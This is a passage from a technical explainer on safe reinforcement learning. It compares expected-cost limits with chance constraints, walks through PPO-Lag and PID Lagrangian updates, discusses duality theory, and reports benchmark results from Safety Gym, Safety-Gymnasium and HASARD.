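# Chance constraints and expected-cost limits in safe reinforcement learning

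## Two ways to set a safety limit for a learning controller

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to do a task well while keeping some kind of harm within a stated limit. Most methods limit the average harm per run of the controller. A smaller group limits the probability that a run goes wrong, and some methods use stricter substitutes for that probability because they are easier to compute. The choice of limit can matter a great deal when harm varies widely from run to run, as with collisions, where most runs may pass without incident while a few go very badly.

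### Reward, cost and a robot among hazards

In reinforcement learning, a controller, usually called an agent, interacts with a process in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the state of the process, s, and takes an action, a. The process then moves to a new state, partly at random, and the controller receives a number called the reward, r. A policy, π, maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. An episode, often called a trajectory, is one complete run from a starting state to termination or the time limit. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

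The example throughout is a small simulated robot performing PointGoal1, a task from OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of test environments. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that moves in a plane among eight randomly placed hazards, with each action consisting of two numbers between −1 and 1. The robot earns some reward for approaching a goal and more for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new place. Each episode starts with a new layout of hazards and typically lasts 1,000 steps, according to *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024). *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the hazards often lie on the way to the goal and that the robot senses them only through a coarse, lidar-like signal. Driving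 through a hazard does not necessarily slow the robot down, so the quickest route often goes through one.

A separate signal, the cost c, measures harm. For the robot, c is 1 at every step it spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise. The total cost, C, is the sum of these costs over an episode, and the engineer sets a limit, d, for that total. The published results for *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark with the same kind of task, use a limit of 25, which for this robot means 25 steps in a hazard out of 1,000.

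In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki give two reasons not to handle safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure exceeds a threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the same number, especially when human lives are at stake. Their second reason is practical: a large penalty will generally steer the policy away from explosions, but the engineer cannot tell from the penalty's size how probable an explosion remains.

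Keeping the two signals separate means checking both, because a robot that parks in a clear spot for the whole episode has a cost of zero but does nothing useful.

### The two constraints

The standard mathematical model here is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function r, a cost function c, a distribution over starting states, a maximum episode length H and a budget d. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, and not on the path that led there. For an episode of T steps, with T at most H, the two totals are

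$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t .$$

Many papers discount these sums, so later steps count for less. The totals above weight every step equally. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) also evaluates trained policies this way, although the software it tests trains on discounted values.

In both formulations the aim is to maximise the average return, E[R]. The condition attached to that aim is what differs:

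| Expected-cost constraint | Chance constraint |
|---|---|
| E[C] ≤ d | Pr(C > d) ≤ ε |
| Averaged over episodes, the cost must be at most d. | The probability that an episode's cost exceeds d must be at most ε. |

The probability on the right is the violation probability, the long-run share of episodes that go over budget. The engineer picks ε, say 0.05. Under the expected-cost constraint, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones, and the size of every overrun affects the average. The chance constraint allows no such offsetting. An episode with a cost of 26 and an episode with a cost of 900 each count as one violation, and an episode with a cost of 24 counts as none. A CMDP in the narrow sense uses the left-hand condition. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) calls the model with the right-hand condition a chance-constrained MDP,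 and writes the condition as a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying within budget.

The right-hand condition also changes what information the controller needs. Suppose the robot is at step 900, with a hazard between it and the goal. If it has used 2 units of its budget, it can take a ten-step short cut through the hazard without violating the constraint. If it has used 24, the same short cut turns the episode into a violation. If it has used 60, the episode is already a violation, and further cost doesn't change that. The robot's position and sensor readings may be identical in all three cases. Lu and Yi therefore let the policy depend on the remaining budget as well as the state, a technique called state augmentation.

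### Staying within a budget and staying in a safe set

Some chance constraints have no budget in them at all. They concern a safe set of states, which the system must not leave at any time during the episode:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon .$$

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adopts this form, which it describes as extensively used in the control of stochastic systems. A violation here means leaving the safe set, and the violation probability is the share of episodes in which that happens. Suppose the robot's safe set is all the ground outside the hazards, and a policy clips the edge of a hazard for five steps in every episode. Its cost is always 5, so it never exceeds a budget of d = 25, but it leaves the safe set every time. Staying within the budget and staying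 in the safe set are equivalent only when d = 0 and each step outside the safe set has a positive cost. A budget suits harm that accumulates and is tolerable in small amounts, while a safe set is a more natural way to describe the danger of a plant exploding.

The safe-set condition is a joint constraint, because a single probability covers all the time steps together. One could instead set a separate limit for each step:

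$$\Pr\big(s_t \notin S_{\text{safe}}\big) \le \varepsilon_t \quad \text{for each } t .$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a cap on the expected cost at each step. When the cost is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, this is the same as a cap on the probability of being unsafe at each step. Such a limit only loosely restricts the share of episodes that contain an unsafe step. If episodes have 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and the steps are independent, about 63% of episodes contain at least one unsafe step. The share is 0.1% if the unsafe steps all fall in a few episodes that are unsafe from beginning to end, and 100% if no episode contains more than one.

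Separate limits on each step can guarantee the joint constraint through Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, so the joint constraint holds if that sum is at most ε. For 1,000 steps and ε = 10%, a limit of 0.01% per step is enough. Wachi and colleagues note that most earlier work avoids the joint constraint, which is hard to solve directly, and uses approximations or extra assumptions instead. Boole's inequality is one of the approximations they describe.

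The sum of the step probabilities can be a very loose upper bound on the probability of a violation. The sum equals the average number of unsafe steps per episode, so it grows with the time spent in a hazard as well as with the number of episodes affected. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard for 50 steps in 1% of its episodes has a sum of 0.5 and a true violation probability of 0.01. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports experiments in which constraining the sum instead of the true probability produced policies markedly safer than the threshold required. The extra caution will often reduce return.

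Even under the exact joint constraint, minimising average expense can favour unsafe actions. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) illustrates this with a small example, in which the expense is an operating expense, separate from safety. One action has no expense and always ends in an unsafe state. The other has an expense of 1 and ends safely half the time. A controller that sometimes takes the first action lowers its average expense only by failing more often, since every safe run still has an expense of 1. Minimising the average therefore favours failing as often as the constraint allows. The paper proposes minimising the expense of the safe runs only.

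### One policy, measured several ways

Two risk measures from finance describe the high end of a cost distribution. Value at risk (VaR) at level ε is the smallest cost that an episode exceeds with probability at most ε. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10%.

A chance constraint on C is a limit on VaR under another name: it requires that VaR at level ε be at most d. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, make this point for optimisation in general and add that CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, which is why a cap on CVaR can stand in for a chance constraint during training. (Their subscripts count the good fraction of outcomes, so their CVaR at 0.9 is the CVaR at 0.1 of Tetteh and Fleming.)

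Tetteh and Fleming give an example that is worth working through in full. A policy runs for 100 episodes. In 90 of them the cost is 0, and in the other 10 it is 100. The budget is 25. Taking these proportions as the policy's long-run behaviour:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 | 10 | Within the budget of 25 |
| Violation probability | 10 / 100 | 10% | Acceptable if ε is 10% or more |
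| CVaR of the worst tenth | (10 × 100) / 10 | 100 | Four times the budget |

The policy easily satisfies the expected-cost constraint, yet one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. Whether it satisfies the chance constraint depends on ε. VaR jumps from 0 at ε = 10% to 100 at ε = 9%.

Changing the cost of the ten bad episodes changes the mean and CVaR, but not the violation probability, as long as each of those episodes still exceeds the budget. If they cost 240 each, the mean rises to 24, which is still within budget, and CVaR rises to 240. If they cost 26 each, the mean drops to 2.6 and CVaR to 26. The violation probability is 10% in both cases, although each bad episode does only about a ninth as much harm in the second.

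### PPO in outline

A constraint must be combined with a learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between running the current policy for a batch of time steps and using that batch to improve it. For each step, the algorithm estimates an advantage, A, which is how much better the chosen action turned out than the policy's usual performance from that state. A second learned function estimates this usual performance by predicting future reward. Gradient ascent then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of actions with a negative one. Repeated passes over the same data can easily change the policy too much and ruin it, so PPO limits the incentive for large changes. It maximises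 the average of min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2)·A), where q is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and the clip function holds q between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, or a bad one 20% less probable, further change in the same direction does not increase the objective. Because of the minimum, changes in the wrong direction still count in full. In the 2017 tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes. (Papers usually call the clipping range ε as well, but it is unrelated to the ε of a chance constraint.) PPO does not account for cost, so PPO-Lag adds a penalty whose weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, rises while the average cost is above its limit and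 falls while it is below.

### Where the two formulations come from

The chance constraint is the older of the two and comes from operations research. Charnes and Cooper proposed it in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) states the idea most plainly: constraint violations are permissible up to specified probability limits. The joint form followed in Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), which restricts the joint probability of several random conditions. Nemirovski and Shapiro see such constraints as a compromise, since enforcing a condition for every possible value of the uncertain data could be too costly or impossible. They also warn that the formulation assumes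 a known probability distribution, which is not always easy to obtain in practice. A learning controller starts without a known distribution and has to estimate what it needs from experience.

The expected-cost constraint entered reinforcement learning through *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999). In the book, a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, minimises one cost while keeping the others below set bounds. Its opening part works through flow and service control in a single-server queue, and the book's concern is with problems of this kind rather than with collisions.

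Geibel and Wysotzki brought the two traditions together. They defined risk as the probability that an episode ends in an "error state", and looked for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user. This limit is a safe-set chance constraint, but they showed that the risk equals the expected value of a cost that is 1 for an episode that ends in error and 0 otherwise, so they could treat the problem as a constrained MDP. Their algorithm combines return and risk in a weighted sum and raises the weight on return until the risk passes the threshold. They tested it on a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the inflow varies at random and the tank's level and concentrations have to stay within set intervals. Other researchers had already solved that problem as a chance-constrained programme by assuming linear dynamics and Gaussian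 randomness. The learning algorithm needed neither assumption, but Geibel and Wysotzki could not guarantee that it would converge. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) objects that learning the risk this way requires repeated visits to error states, which in the applications it considers are car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies.

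## The case for limiting expected cost: PPO-Lag and related methods

Geibel and Wysotzki let the user choose an acceptable risk and left the algorithm to find the weighting that produced it. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI proposed the same approach for deep reinforcement learning, but with the average cost of an episode in place of the risk. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the engineer fixes the fine before training and the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the engineer fixes an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

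Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agree with Geibel and Wysotzki that you cannot tell from the size of a penalty how safe the policy will be, and they add that too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also does not account for harm done while the agent is still learning, which matters if training happens in the real world. They therefore recommend scoring algorithms on the average cost over all of training as well as on the final policy.

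Critics reply that an engineer can misspecify a cost as easily as a reward, so constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that the methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjecture that a learned cost would transfer to new tasks better than a learned reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

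These arguments support chance constraints as much as limits on expected cost. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints and limits on CVaR as possible extensions of their framework. The reasons for preferring expected cost have more to do with how easily an algorithm can learn from it.

### Why the average is easy to learn from

Costs add up over time. Write V_C(s) for the average cost still to come when the policy starts from state s. Leaving discounting aside, it satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next:

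$$V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c + V_C(s')\,\big].$$

PPO already learns a function of this kind for reward, so the same code can learn one for cost. Because the equation doesn't involve the cost accumulated so far, the policy can act on the current state without augmenting it.

The average cost is also linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{s,a} n_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

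where n_π(s, a) is the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s. The average return has the same form. If one policy has an average cost of 10 and another 40, tossing a coin between them before each episode gives an average cost of 25 and an average return halfway between theirs. With finitely many states and actions, the whole problem becomes a linear programme. The probability that C exceeds d has no such expression in terms of the original states, because it depends on how the costs fall together within an episode.

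A third advantage of limiting expected cost is that each episode provides more information. If a robot spends 40 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, the algorithm can trace each of those 40 costs to the actions just before it. Recording only whether the episode went over budget gives a single yes or no for all 1,000 actions. If 1% of episodes go over budget, a batch of 20 contains no violation about 82% of the time. The advantage shrinks when the cost itself is rare. If 99 episodes in 100 have no cost at all, a batch of 20 is usually just as uninformative about the average cost.

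An expected-cost limit also accounts for severity. Even after an episode has gone over budget, each further step in a hazard raises the average cost, so the robot still has a reason to get out, which a chance constraint would not give it.

### One iteration of PPO-Lag

PPO-Lag turns the constrained problem into a search over two things at once, the policy and the multiplier λ. The objective is the Lagrangian,

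$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Training updates the policy to increase the Lagrangian and updates λ to decrease it. When the average cost is above d, decreasing the Lagrangian means raising λ, which gives cost more weight in the next policy update.

Each iteration starts by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The software records the reward and cost at every step, then averages the total cost of each episode over all the episodes to get Ĉ.

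Next the algorithm fits two critics, neural networks that predict how much reward and how much cost will follow from a given state. Some earlier algorithms fitted a single critic to reward and weighted cost combined. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use separate critics because λ may change rapidly, and a combined critic's predictions would then be based on an old value of λ.

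The critics yield an advantage for reward, A_R, and another for cost, A_C. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard and the cost critic predicts 6 more units of cost. The robot drives in, which costs 1, and the critic now predicts 8. Ignoring discounting, the cost advantage of that action is 1 + 8 − 6 = 3, meaning 3 units more cost than the policy usually incurs from there. (Implementations generally blend estimates that look several steps ahead.) Say that the short cut has a reward advantage of 1.2. PPO-Lag combines the two:

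$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.2 the result is (1.2 − 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.5, and training makes the short cut more likely. With λ = 0.5 it is (1.2 − 1.5) / 1.5 = −0.2, and training makes it less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from changing the policy too much.

The policy update is then ordinary PPO, with the combined advantage in the clipped objective. Stooke and colleagues vary this slightly by giving the reward and cost parts separate clipped objectives.

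Last comes the multiplier, with step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big).$$

This rule uses only the mean cost, so λ changes by the same amount whether every episode in a batch has a cost of 30 or half have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 60.

### Why the multiplier lags, and what PID control adds

Suppose d = 25, the step size is 0.01, the multiplier starts at 0, and the mean costs in four successive iterations are 60, 45, 30 and 20.

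| Iteration | Mean cost | Mean cost − 25 | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The mean cost halves between the first iteration and the third, but λ keeps rising because it is a running sum of past overruns. It starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. Suppose a multiplier of 0.40 would hold the average cost at 25. If the cost stays at 20, λ takes three more iterations to fall to 0.40, and in the meantime the robot is more cautious than the limit requires and loses return. The policy also takes time to respond to a weaker penalty, so λ may have dropped well below 0.40 by the time the cost has climbed back to 25. If so, the cost rises past the limit and the cycle repeats.

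Control engineers call a rule that responds to the running sum of past errors integral control. In such a cycle λ peaks as the cost crosses the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself has peaked. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag when training Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, to press buttons while avoiding hazards. They explain it with a simplified continuous-time model that Platt and Barr analysed in 1988. Write x for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and α for the multiplier's step size. The two updates together give

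$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0 ,$$

which resembles the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the cost towards its limit. The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions, supplies the friction, and if there is too little of it the cost swings past the limit and back.

Their remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

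$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P(\hat C - d) + K_I I + K_D \max(0,\ \hat C - \hat C_{\text{prev}})\big).$$

Here I is the running sum of past overruns, which the algorithm keeps at or above 0, and Ĉ_prev is the mean cost from the previous iteration. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is essentially the ordinary PPO-Lag rule.

The proportional term responds to the current overrun. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0, the four costs in the table give multipliers of 1.05, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45. The penalty is strongest when the overrun is largest and eases as the cost falls. (In a real run, the stronger penalty would also change the later costs.) In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction. The derivative term responds to increases in cost. If the mean cost jumps from 10 to 20, a K_D of 0.02 adds 0.2 to the multiplier, even though the cost is still below the limit of 25. The derivative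 term ignores decreases, so it never impedes them. The integral term is still needed because the other two fall to zero once the cost settles at its limit, and only the accumulated sum can then keep λ at the required value.

In the 2020 experiments, the ordinary rule produced oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in a majority of the Safety Gym environments. On Doggo's button task, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits tested, from 50 to 200, while return stayed good. A larger step size for the ordinary rule also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and return suffered. The steadier PID penalty let the agent keep improving at its task in every iteration. Stooke and colleagues measured safety by adding up, over all of training, the amount by which the mean cost exceeded the limit, so a policy whose mean stayed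 within the limit would score perfectly however high the cost of its worst episodes.

The required multiplier λ also depends on units. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, the optimal policy stays the same, but λ and the controller's settings must be ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this change, learning on PointGoal1 was almost identical when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

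### The zero duality gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) show in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a weight on cost can, in one sense, reproduce the constraint. If no weight could, damping the multiplier would be of limited use.

Let P\* be the highest average return among policies that meet the limit. For any fixed λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, including those that exceed the limit. D(λ) is never below P\*, because a policy within the limit loses nothing in the Lagrangian and gains λ for every unit of unused budget. D\*, the lowest value of D(λ) over all multipliers, is therefore the tightest of these upper bounds on P\*, and D\* − P\* is the duality gap. Nonconvex problems, which include reinforcement learning, can have a positive gap.

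Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The theorem covers discounted totals over an infinite horizon, with the maximum taken over all possible policies, not only those that a particular network can represent. The proof uses the linearity described above. For any two policies, there is a third whose discounted visit frequencies are an average of theirs, so its return and cost are averages too. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which means that some linear penalty on cost gives the same optimal value as the limit itself.

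Suppose, for example, that the robot can take a fast route with a return of 20 and a cost of 50, or a detour with a return of 10 and a cost of 0. With a cost limit of d = 25, its best policy takes each route half the time, for an average return of 15 at an average cost of 25, so P\* = 15. In the Lagrangian, the fast route has a value of 20 − 25λ and the detour has a value of 10 + 25λ. The larger of these values is smallest at λ = 0.2, where both equal 15, so D\* = 15 and the duality gap is zero.

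At λ = 0.2, however, the fast route, the detour and every mixture of the two have the same Lagrangian value. An algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian may therefore still return the fast route, at twice the permitted cost. The fast route is the only optimum slightly below 0.2, and the detour is the only optimum slightly above it, so the policy can flip between them as the multiplier moves around 0.2. The theorem equates two numbers but does not guarantee that the final policy is within the limit. Even the correct mixture has a cost of 50 in half its episodes, which the expected-cost constraint permits.

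*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an optimistic reading of the theorem, in which a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one except that the right multipliers must be found, which is relatively simple. For neural networks, this reading requires further assumptions. Paternain and colleagues show that restricting the policy to a network changes the optimum by at most a constant times ν / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and ν measures how far the network's action probabilities may be from those of the policy it has to imitate. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ν times the constant. They concede that the usual networks aren't flexible enough for this result to apply, because such networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, a network of this kind can't steer left half the time and right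 half the time without also often going straight.

The convergence proof by Paternain and colleagues also assumes that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best possible Lagrangian. PPO-Lag makes one limited policy update before changing λ again, and it is hard to check how far the result is from the best. In a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, Paternain and colleagues could compute the exact optimum for each multiplier, and the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and levelled off near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps.

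The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval and the policy has to do well in the worst case. The duality gap is then positive, and it disappears when the interval shrinks to a point. An engineer who trains in a simulator and wants a guarantee for a range of possible real robots therefore can't rely on the 2019 theorem.

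### How closely trained policies keep to the limit

In the 2019 Safety Gym tests, an early benchmark, PPO-Lag and a similar method based on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, did better than constrained policy optimization (CPO). CPO is a more complex method that calculates a penalty from scratch at each update and comes with theoretical bounds on cost. OpenAI called the result surprising because it contradicted an earlier one.

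In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, between 0.1 and 10, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks with the Point robot, including PointGoal1, and four have simulated walking or running bodies that must obey a speed limit. Each setting had ten independent training runs of 35 million steps. The curve of return against cost had a different shape for each task. On a circling task, return fell steeply when the permitted cost went below about 20 but barely changed above that. For Hopper, a one-legged body, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again.

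Spoor and colleagues then used these curves to find the λ that should match a given limit, and trained with that λ fixed. With a limit of 25, mean costs on the four speed-limited tasks were between 0.5 and 6.3. With a limit of 400, mean cost exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, by about 100 in the worst case. At the lower limit, the four-legged Ant had a mean return of −2,602, while the automatic methods reached more than 3,300. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch to smoothing in the curves. Their runs already included the gradient rescaling of Stooke and colleagues, so differences in reward scale are unlikely to be the main cause.

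The automatic updates came much closer to the lower limit, as these averages from the last 5% of training show:

| Task and cost limit | PPO-Lag: return | PPO-Lag: mean cost | PID version: return | PID version: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,683 | 24.5 | 1,444 | 26.6 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 3,128 | 22.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,746 | 22.3 | 2,965 | 16.8 |
| Ant, 25 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |
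| Hopper, 400 | 1,683 | 357.8 | 1,713 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d, 400 | 3,400 | 381.7 | 4,089 | 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 2,940 | 315.4 | 3,366 | 387.0 |
| Ant, 400 | 2,727 | 323.5 | 2,204 | 376.7 |

Averaged over ten runs, PPO-Lag exceeded the limit in one of the eight cases and the PID version in three, and neither had the higher return in every case. The runs often differed widely. The PID version's cost on HalfCheetah had a mean of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3, so a single run could easily exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues choose a best method only from those that meet the limit. They name none for PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, which implies that none of the three met it on average. They ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

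The comparison is a weak test of PID control. Spoor and colleagues used a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With that K_P, the proportional term adds only 0.004 to the multiplier when the mean cost is 40 units over the limit. Stooke and colleagues had mostly used K_P values of 0.25 and 1.

PID control does better in a benchmark with quite different tasks. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks on the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty, in which the agent sees only the game's images. They trained each method for 500 million steps in five independent runs. In Collateral Damage the agent stands still with a rocket launcher and has to hit distant moving enemies without harming neutral characters nearby. The published costs suggest a limit of 5:

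| Level | PPO without a constraint: reward / mean cost | PPO-Lag: reward / mean cost | PID version: reward / mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| 2 | 53.6 / 61.1 | 18.9 / 5.6 | 27.2 / 5.1 |
| 3 | 34.9 / 84.4 | 12.2 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 5.0 |

Both methods removed most of the cost but also gave up a large part of the reward. The PID version kept closer to the limit and earned 49% more reward than PPO-Lag on the first level, 44% more on the second and 19% more on the third. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, PPO-Lag had a mean cost of 9.7, against 5.1 for the PID version, and a lower reward. Tomilin and colleagues attribute PPO-Lag's fluctuations to the constant adjustment of the multiplier. They describe the PID version as consistently meeting its constraints, which slightly overstates the result,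 since means such as 5.1 are over the limit. When they raised or lowered the limit on the first level, PPO-Lag's cost followed it, although in some tasks the reward changed disproportionately. The agents chose from a short list of discrete actions, so the results may not carry over to continuous control.

*Saute RL* (2022) found no such benefit in an earlier comparison on continuous-control tasks. Even after considerable tuning, there was no significant difference between the PID method and the TRPO version of the ordinary Lagrangian method, and on one task none of the Lagrangian methods converged. On a driving task, the PID method's mean cost was 13.7, but one training episode in a hundred had a cost of about 83 or more.

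## The case for limiting the probability of violation directly

A mean cost of 13.7 with one episode in a hundred above 83 may be tolerable when a unit of cost is a step spent in a marked-out hazard, but it is much harder to accept when a unit is a collision with a pedestrian. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected-cost constraint can hold even if every episode contains a violation, provided the total harm stays within the limit. They argue that a single collision is unacceptable in autonomous driving, so the vehicle should stay inside a safe set for the whole episode. They consider it too ambitious to require this of every episode, so they require it only with high probability.

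A chance constraint also tolerates some collisions, but it lets the designer directly limit the fraction of episodes that fail. Setting ε = 0.001 means that at most one episode in a thousand fails in the long run, however much the harm varies between episodes.

Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, arrive at the chance constraint by ruling out the alternatives. A worst-case constraint, which must hold whatever happens, tends to make the controller too cautious and only works if the random disturbances are bounded. An expected-cost constraint, they say, leaves a violation probability of roughly 50%. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, give the same figure. It is about right when a quantity such as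 temperature varies symmetrically around its average and the optimiser has pushed that average up to the limit, but it isn't a general rule. In the example from Tetteh and Fleming, the violation probability was 10%, and a policy with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode never exceeds a budget of 25.

An expected-cost limit can also enforce a chance constraint if it is strict enough, through Boole's inequality. Chen and colleagues bound the return that this indirect route gives up. Let P\* be the best return under the chance constraint, and P̂ the best return when the expected number of unsafe steps must be at most ε. Then, for an episode with T + 1 states,

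$$\hat P \;\le\; P^* \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where λ̂ is the optimal multiplier of the indirect problem, meaning the rate at which return rises as the permitted share of unsafe steps rises. If λ̂ is 300 and ε is 0.01, the direct limit can add at most about 3 to the return. Chen and colleagues present this as a better trade-off between safety and return, but the inequality also allows the two returns to be equal. It shows that the direct limit is never worse, assuming that the policy class can represent any policy and that training finds the best one.

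### The indicator cost

Let Z be 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 for any other. The average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \Pr(C > d),$$

and the chance constraint becomes E[Z] ≤ ε. This is an expected-cost constraint with a different cost, the indicator cost, and a different limit. Geibel and Wysotzki relied on the same identity for their error states.

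PPO-Lag can enforce the new constraint with few changes. The new cost is 1 at the step where the episode's total original cost first exceeds d, or where the robot first leaves the safe set, and 0 at every other step. The cost critic then predicts the probability of a future violation instead of the amount of future harm. The multiplier update uses v̂, the share of episodes in the batch with a violation, in place of the mean cost, and ε in place of d.

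The two approaches therefore differ in the cost signal at least as much as in the optimiser. PPO-Lag limits average harm when its cost is the number of steps in a hazard, and it limits the violation probability when its cost is Z.

The average indicator cost equals the probability of violation only if the cost is undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 has a weight of only about 0.00004 at the start of the episode, so a discounted constraint would barely restrict late violations.

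Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use this version of PPO-Lag as a baseline for a method of their own. Their violation is a failure to reach a goal, not a collision. An episode costs 1 if, for example, the controller has not got a pendulum upright by the end, and the limit on the average is 0.05, which means that at least 95% of episodes must succeed. They leave the cost undiscounted and update the multiplier from the failure rate in newly completed episodes. Two of their four tasks use TD3, another learning algorithm, in place of PPO. These are the results for three tasks at a late stage of training, from 100 trials each:

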